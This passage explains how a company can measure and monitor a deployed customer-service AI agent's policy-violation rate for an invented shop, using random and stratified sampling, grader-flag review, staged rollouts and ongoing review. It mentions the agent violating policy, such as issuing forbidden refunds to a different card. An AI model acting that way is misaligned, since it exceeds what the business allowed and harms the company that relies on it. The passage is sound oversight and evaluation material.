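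After launch, a developer can measure the violation rate by grading a random sample of real conversations. A real conversation has no prepared answer key, so a person or a model has to read it and check it against the policy. It also happens only once, so the developer can use the sample to estimate f̄ but not pass^k. To find out whether a violation happens every time or one time in fifty, the developer can turn the conversation into a test task and run it repeatedly.

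If the true violation rate is 0.257%, a simple random sample of 1,000 conversations from the invented shop would contain only two or three violations, and the estimated rate would have a standard error of 0.16 percentage points. Reviewers can get a more precise estimate by choosing more conversations from the risky request types and weighting each type's rate by its share of the traffic. With 250 order-status conversations, 400 returns and 350 refunds to a different card, the standard error falls to 0.09 points, about the same as for 3,300 conversations chosen at random. Reviewers should still choose some conversations at random from all the traffic, because the riskiest type may be one that nobody has thought of.

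Reviewers who read only the conversations that customers complain about or an automatic grader flags will find violations but can't measure their rate. Suppose the grader flags 500 of 100,000 conversations, and reviewers confirm 200 of them as violations. If they also read 1,000 random conversations from the 99,500 that weren't flagged and find no violations, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 300 violations among those 99,500. The total could then be anywhere from 200 to about 500.

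When a company changes the agent, it can release the new version to a few customers first. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends sending it 5 to 10% of traffic, watching error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and returning to the old version if the results get worse. For the invented shop, 5% of two days' traffic is about 330 conversations. If reviewers read all of them, they have a 96% chance of seeing at least one violation when the new version's violation rate is 1%, but only a 28% chance when it is 0.1%. User feedback alone would miss many violations, because a customer who receives a forbidden refund has no reason to complain.

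The review has to continue after the first weeks. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI also updated its instructions to the models during those periods, so the variation has more than one possible cause. A rate measured in the month after launch may therefore be out of date a few months later, even if the company has kept the same model.
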